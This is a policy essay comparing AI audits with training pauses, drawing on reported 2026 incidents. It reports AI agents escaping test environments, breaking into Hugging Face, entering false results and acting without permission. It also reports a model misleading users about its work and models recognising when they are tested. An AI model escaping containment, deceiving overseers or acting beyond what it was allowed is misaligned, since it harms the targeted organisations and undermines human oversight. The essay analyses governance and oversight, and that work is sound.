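If skipping a safety test let the larger company release a model early and earn an extra $10 million, a $3 million state penalty would not deter it, even if the state was certain to find out. An EU fine of $1.5 billion would outweigh the gain if the company thought its chance of paying was above 0.7%. An auditor makes both penalties more likely, but only the EU fine is large enough for that to affect whether the company skips the test.

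Illinois could fine a company more than once. If an auditor found ten violations and a court imposed the maximum fine for each, the total would be $28 million, still less than 0.06% of $50 billion. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a release that skipped ten required tests might be ten violations or one.

A company may still care about a small penalty because losing in court would embarrass it and help other people sue. Those effects are hard to predict and are weakest when a company's customers have few alternatives. Illinois requires audits but has no threat comparable to the one in the Gujarat experiment, where the worst polluters cut their pollution when auditors began reporting truthfully to a regulator that could close their plants.

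### How old an audit's findings can be

An annual audit can arrive too late to influence the decisions it describes. If an auditor reports at the end of a 12-month period and the developer publishes the report a month later, the earliest conduct it covers is 13 months old.

AI could change a great deal in that time. One common measure of progress is the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(13/4), or about 9.5, in 13 months. If an auditor began by examining how a developer supervised models that could do one-hour tasks, the developer would have models that could do tasks of more than nine hours by the time the public read the report.

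| Audit schedule | Age of the earliest conduct at publication | Growth in task length by then |
|---|---|---|
| Annual, with four months to write and publish the report | 16 months | 16 times |
| Annual, with one month to publish | 13 months | 9.5 times |
| Every six months, with one month to publish | 7 months | 3.4 times |
| Review that begins after an event and ends in publication two months later | 2 months | 1.4 times |

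The case in the first row is realistic in Illinois, because the 30 days start when the developer receives the report and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish it. The developer also has until the end of 2028 to hire its first auditor, so the first report might not appear until 2029.

As AI models take on longer tasks, some audit findings become obsolete faster than others. If the safety team could not block a release last January, it probably still can't, unless the company has changed its procedures. A finding that the monitoring system caught 95% of attempts to escape a test may mean little for a model that works nine times as long without supervision.

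Audits triggered by events, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend, would narrow the gap. The law could require a short review whenever a developer begins using a much more capable model, changes its safety framework, or has a serious incident. The auditor would examine only what had changed since the last annual audit. If the developer had to give the auditor the test results before release, it could receive the findings in time to act on them.

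Illinois already requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, so legislators could make both events trigger a review. But the state's Act counts a model as deployed only when people outside the company can use it, so a review triggered by deployment would miss models that stay inside the company. The developer's own use should therefore trigger a review too. Developers could also try to avoid reviews by describing a major new model as a minor update. A measurable trigger, such as a doubling of the computing power used in training or a set increase in test scores, would make this harder, though some important improvements might not reach it.

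### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

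IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rely on general laws that long predate the state's rules on frontier AI, so Bonta did not need an audit duty to sue.

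OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face and that it could have responded sooner to some of the warning signs. Bonta's further allegations remain unproven. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He blames a company culture that he says puts growth ahead of safety. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

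Bonta has called the attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK reports that the figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on either claim.

According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. Other companies' incidents support his point that the problem is widespread, but they don't show that OpenAI took enough care. They might also help Bonta argue that OpenAI should have seen the danger.

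METR and Redwood Research investigated only after the attack. An earlier audit could have helped settle what OpenAI knew, for example if an auditor had examined the test environment in May and warned that agents could reach the internet.

The complaint asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities Bonta named, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it instead counted a million misled customers, each entity would owe $2.5 billion. A court order could matter more than the money, because it could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models, a power no Illinois auditor has. But OpenAI says it had already strengthened its safeguards before Bonta sued, and a trial could take years. If it ended two years after he filed the case and task lengths kept doubling every four months, the judge would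 be writing rules for models that could complete tasks 64 times as long as models could in November 2026.

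## Whether a pause can be kept, and how it compares with audits

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their AI development in 2026. Every halt was voluntary and on the company's own terms, and other work continued. These halts are the best evidence so far of what a frontier developer does when it decides to pause.

### OpenAI's halts in August and September

After OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each job and let some resume under tighter controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

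On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model at that level during development, not only before release. The company therefore delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its new security requirements were in place. It began releasing Astra six days later.

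OpenAI's management decided when to stop and when to restart. Under the company's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but management has the final say, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. By 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was also rewriting that framework, so it was changing the rules for dangerous models while deciding whether its own models could safely continue. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration that it would delay Astra's release, but neither of OpenAI's posts names an outside body that confirmed the halt.

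OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

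OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the company's public statements could have believed the pause was still in force. A rival that had slowed down in response would have been waiting for a company that was already training. METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for weaknesses they had found in its monitoring that summer. The press reports also mention no outside check of the repairs that ended the September pause.

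OpenAI made a separate decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model misled users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so withholding this one did not stop the underlying development work.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its later halts

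Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely control, but it withdrew the promise in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them.

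Every developer can give that reason for not going first. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception for when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI may use the exception only if the overall risk does not increase.

Five months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models. The pause came after the incidents it disclosed in late July and lasted several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and researchers who normally do pretraining, the first stage of building a model, worked on safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

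The public learned of the halt at the end of August. Earlier that month, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have thought the halt was too narrow to count as slowing down. But if the halt had already begun by then, outsiders misunderstood what the company was doing.

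On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It will wait further if its safeguards are not ready. No incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that small-scale research continues. Anthropic also released two new frontier models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

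Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 6% in 11 days and 27% in six weeks. The two pauses could have held back at most that much growth, because research continued during both.

The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors, as its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, because Amodei's essay also described how Claude was helping the company replace outside software, which attracted attention on the stock market. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

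These cases show that a company may pause without a binding promise, but not that it would pause for a year or when a rival was about to overtake it.

### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have kept a much stricter pause. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. One would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

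Researchers appear to have kept to the request. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people asking for the halt included leaders of the field who would have to stop their own work. The halt covered only the most worrying experiments, no company yet had a product at stake, and it lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded.

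In 1977, while racing other teams to copy the insulin gene, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet approved for such work.

The American pause on "gain-of-function" research was less complete. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

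The government could enforce this pause by withholding money, but that gave it no control over privately funded or foreign research. The definition also left room for judgment, because whether it covered an experiment depended on a forecast of the result. In 2016 NIH accepted that a project on bat coronaviruses, partly based at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, was outside the pause because nobody expected the altered viruses to become more dangerous. The researchers had to stop and notify NIH if a virus grew much better than the original. A pause on AI training that "might" produce a dangerous ability would have the same weakness, since it would also depend on a forecast.

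The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review of risky projects before they received money. The review panel examined only a handful of projects in the following years, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause.

As with biology in 1974, only a few organisations can do the most advanced AI work. But these organisations earn billions of dollars from it, and governments see it as a source of national power. A request from respected scientists is therefore unlikely to bring about a pause, as the response to the 2023 open letter showed.

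### How outsiders could check an agreed pause

A limit on large training runs is easier to check than most limits on research because the runs need so many chips. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a well-used Nvidia H100 achieves. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The chips, cooling and other equipment would draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company.

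A training run at the lower limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 operations, would take 290 chips running for 100 days. The chips would need about 0.4 megawatts, too little to stand out in an ordinary data centre. A stricter limit therefore prevents more of the dangerous training but requires inspectors to find much smaller sites.

Inspectors could use several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could show | What exists now | What it could miss |
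|---|---|---|---|
| Records of computing use | How many chips a job used, and for how long | Companies and cloud providers keep records, but no international inspector can demand them | False records, or one large run recorded as many small ones |
| Chip location | Whether chips have moved to an undeclared site | Export records and early technical tools, but no worldwide register | What a chip is computing |
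| Site inspections | Whether equipment and activity match the records | No international inspectorate | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Whistleblowers | Secret runs and false statements | Legal protection for some employees in California | Work known to only a few loyal staff |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether a company has really stopped a particular run | METR at Anthropic, and narrower arrangements at OpenAI | Companies that invite nobody, and systems the evaluator can't see |

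A chip's location can be checked by timing its reply to a message. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the chip replies within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The chip also needs a secret key, or a nearby computer could answer in its place.

It is much harder to find out what a chip is doing. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which from outside looks similar to answering customers' questions. If OpenAI had moved the spare chips to its products during its August halt, an electricity meter could not have confirmed the halt, and someone would have had to examine the jobs running on the chips.

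Whistleblowers could reveal a secret training run, since a large one needs many engineers. But breaking a voluntary pause may not pose a catastrophic risk or break the law, so California's whistleblower protection might not apply. An engineer might be protected if the company had also lied to the public about having stopped. A binding agreement would make her legal position clearer.

Embedded evaluators are the most practical way to check whether the current leading AI companies are keeping to a pause. METR's access at Anthropic should let it confirm whether pretraining starts before January. METR could not confirm anything about a company without embedded evaluators, and no inspector could account for a stolen copy of a model running elsewhere. Limits on computing power also do not cover better training methods or the use of existing models to do AI research.

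A limit on ability would cover more of these gaps, but it needs a measure that outsiders can check. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. A company could report scores within such a limit while its models became much better at long tasks.

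### Audits and pauses compared

An audit produces information and a pause produces time. Either can be useless if nobody uses what it produces.

| | Audit | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find out whether a company's claims are true or its conduct meets a standard | Prevent a dangerous step until people are ready for it |
| Trigger | A date, a release or an incident | A date, a law or a danger sign |
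| Who decides | The auditor reaches the conclusion; the company or a regulator decides what to do | The company, a regulator or the parties to an agreement |
| Information needed | Records, staff and often the model itself | What has stopped everywhere, and whether it is safe to restart |
| Cost | Fees, staff time and some risk to secrets | Delayed products and research, and possibly lost ground to rivals |
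| If one company or country refuses | Others can still be audited, but nobody learns about the one that refused | The one that refused may take the lead, and others may give up the pause |
| Typical failure | A narrow or lenient report that changes nothing | Exceptions, secret work or a restart before the problem is solved |
| What remains afterwards | A report and better records | Whatever safeguards, research and rules people completed in the time |

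A developer's refusal to take part does much less damage to an audit system than to a pause. If one of five developers refuses audits, the public still learns something about the other four, whereas a developer that refuses to pause continues alone and may soon have the most dangerous model. This is a good reason to start audits without waiting for a worldwide agreement, but audits can't replace stopping a dangerous training run.

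### A warning during training

Suppose a developer is training a model on 30,000 chips for 100 days. On day 40, an automated test unexpectedly indicates that the unfinished model can break into well-defended networks.

An annual audit like the one in Illinois would have no effect on day 40. The auditor might arrive eight months later, find the test result and check whether staff followed the company's framework. If the framework allowed training to continue, the auditor could report full compliance. An embedded evaluator might see the result within days and warn the board, but under the current agreements the company could still finish the run.

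A pause on all runs of this size would have prevented the model from reaching day 40. It would also have stopped many harmless runs, and nobody would have discovered this one's ability. If the run was below the legal limit, the pause would not have affected it.

A conditional pause would stop the run when the warning appeared, but someone would have to decide whether the warning was real. Suppose the developer uses 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A harmless model would set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. A rule that imposed a long halt after any alarm would soon lose support. A better rule would stop the run briefly while an evaluator repeated the test. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the developer would lose about $1.4 million for each day of the pause, or less if it could use the chips for something else.

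If the alarm was real, the developer would have to show that it could control the model before continuing. It might build a stronger test environment and have the evaluator try to break out of it. The evaluator would also need to check the security of the saved model, which could still be stolen after the run stopped. The rule would have to specify whether training stayed stopped if the evaluator remained unsure. Otherwise, the developer would probably take that doubt as permission to continue.

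Astra's development followed roughly this course, except that OpenAI itself judged the danger sign, the remedy and the restart. It restarted the large run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI may have been right that the new safeguards were good enough, but outside testers later could not tell whether the model was safe, and they had no power over either decision.

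### Safety cases as a condition for training

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed that developers build a safety case for reinforcement learning on frontier models, which comes close to joining the two approaches. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release.

OpenAI's guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. During training, developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating and measure how often models recognise that they are being tested. To contain the models, they would use earlier versions to attack the test environment and repair any gaps. To monitor them, they would keep records that nobody can alter and automatically pause a run when a serious warning appears.

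Some of these measures would give an outside evaluator specific things to check. For example, the guidelines recommend thresholds that block training when a model recognises tests too often. Astra could recognise them about half the time, so this rule would have blocked its training with a limit of 10% but not with a limit of 60%. Unalterable records would also help investigators, but they would not keep out false results that agents enter themselves, as some did in the Hugging Face case.

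The proposal has large gaps. It covers reinforcement learning but not internal use or release, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case also applies only to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A good case for a model in a sealed test environment would therefore be little evidence that the same model is safe with access to an employee's passwords.

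By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. Both bodies belong to OpenAI or its foundation. An outside evaluator could make the reviews more credible, but only if it saw the full safety case and could report that the case was inadequate.

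Someone would also need the power to act on that report. OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models pass an agreed level of ability, but it has left open who would enforce this. Its proposal for international standards would not automatically lead to licences or compulsory approval, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said in June that government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases. Amodei's November principles would let officials block training too. They would also require a risk assessment when a company begins training a new frontier model, early enough for the company and an evaluator to agree on which signs should stop the training.

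Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could give their safety cases a common set of thresholds. But the founders would have to follow those thresholds, so they have an interest in keeping them lenient. A company outside the group could ignore the thresholds unless a government made them law.

Audits and pauses compete in some ways. Legislators have limited time, and a reassuring audit can weaken support for a pause. The same few experts would also be needed to examine companies every year and to judge emergency halts. But if a pause depends on evidence, it is hard to argue that governments must choose between the two. A regulator that can stop a training run but can't see inside the company will stop the wrong runs or act too late, and auditors can only record what happened unless they can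 report to someone with the power to act.
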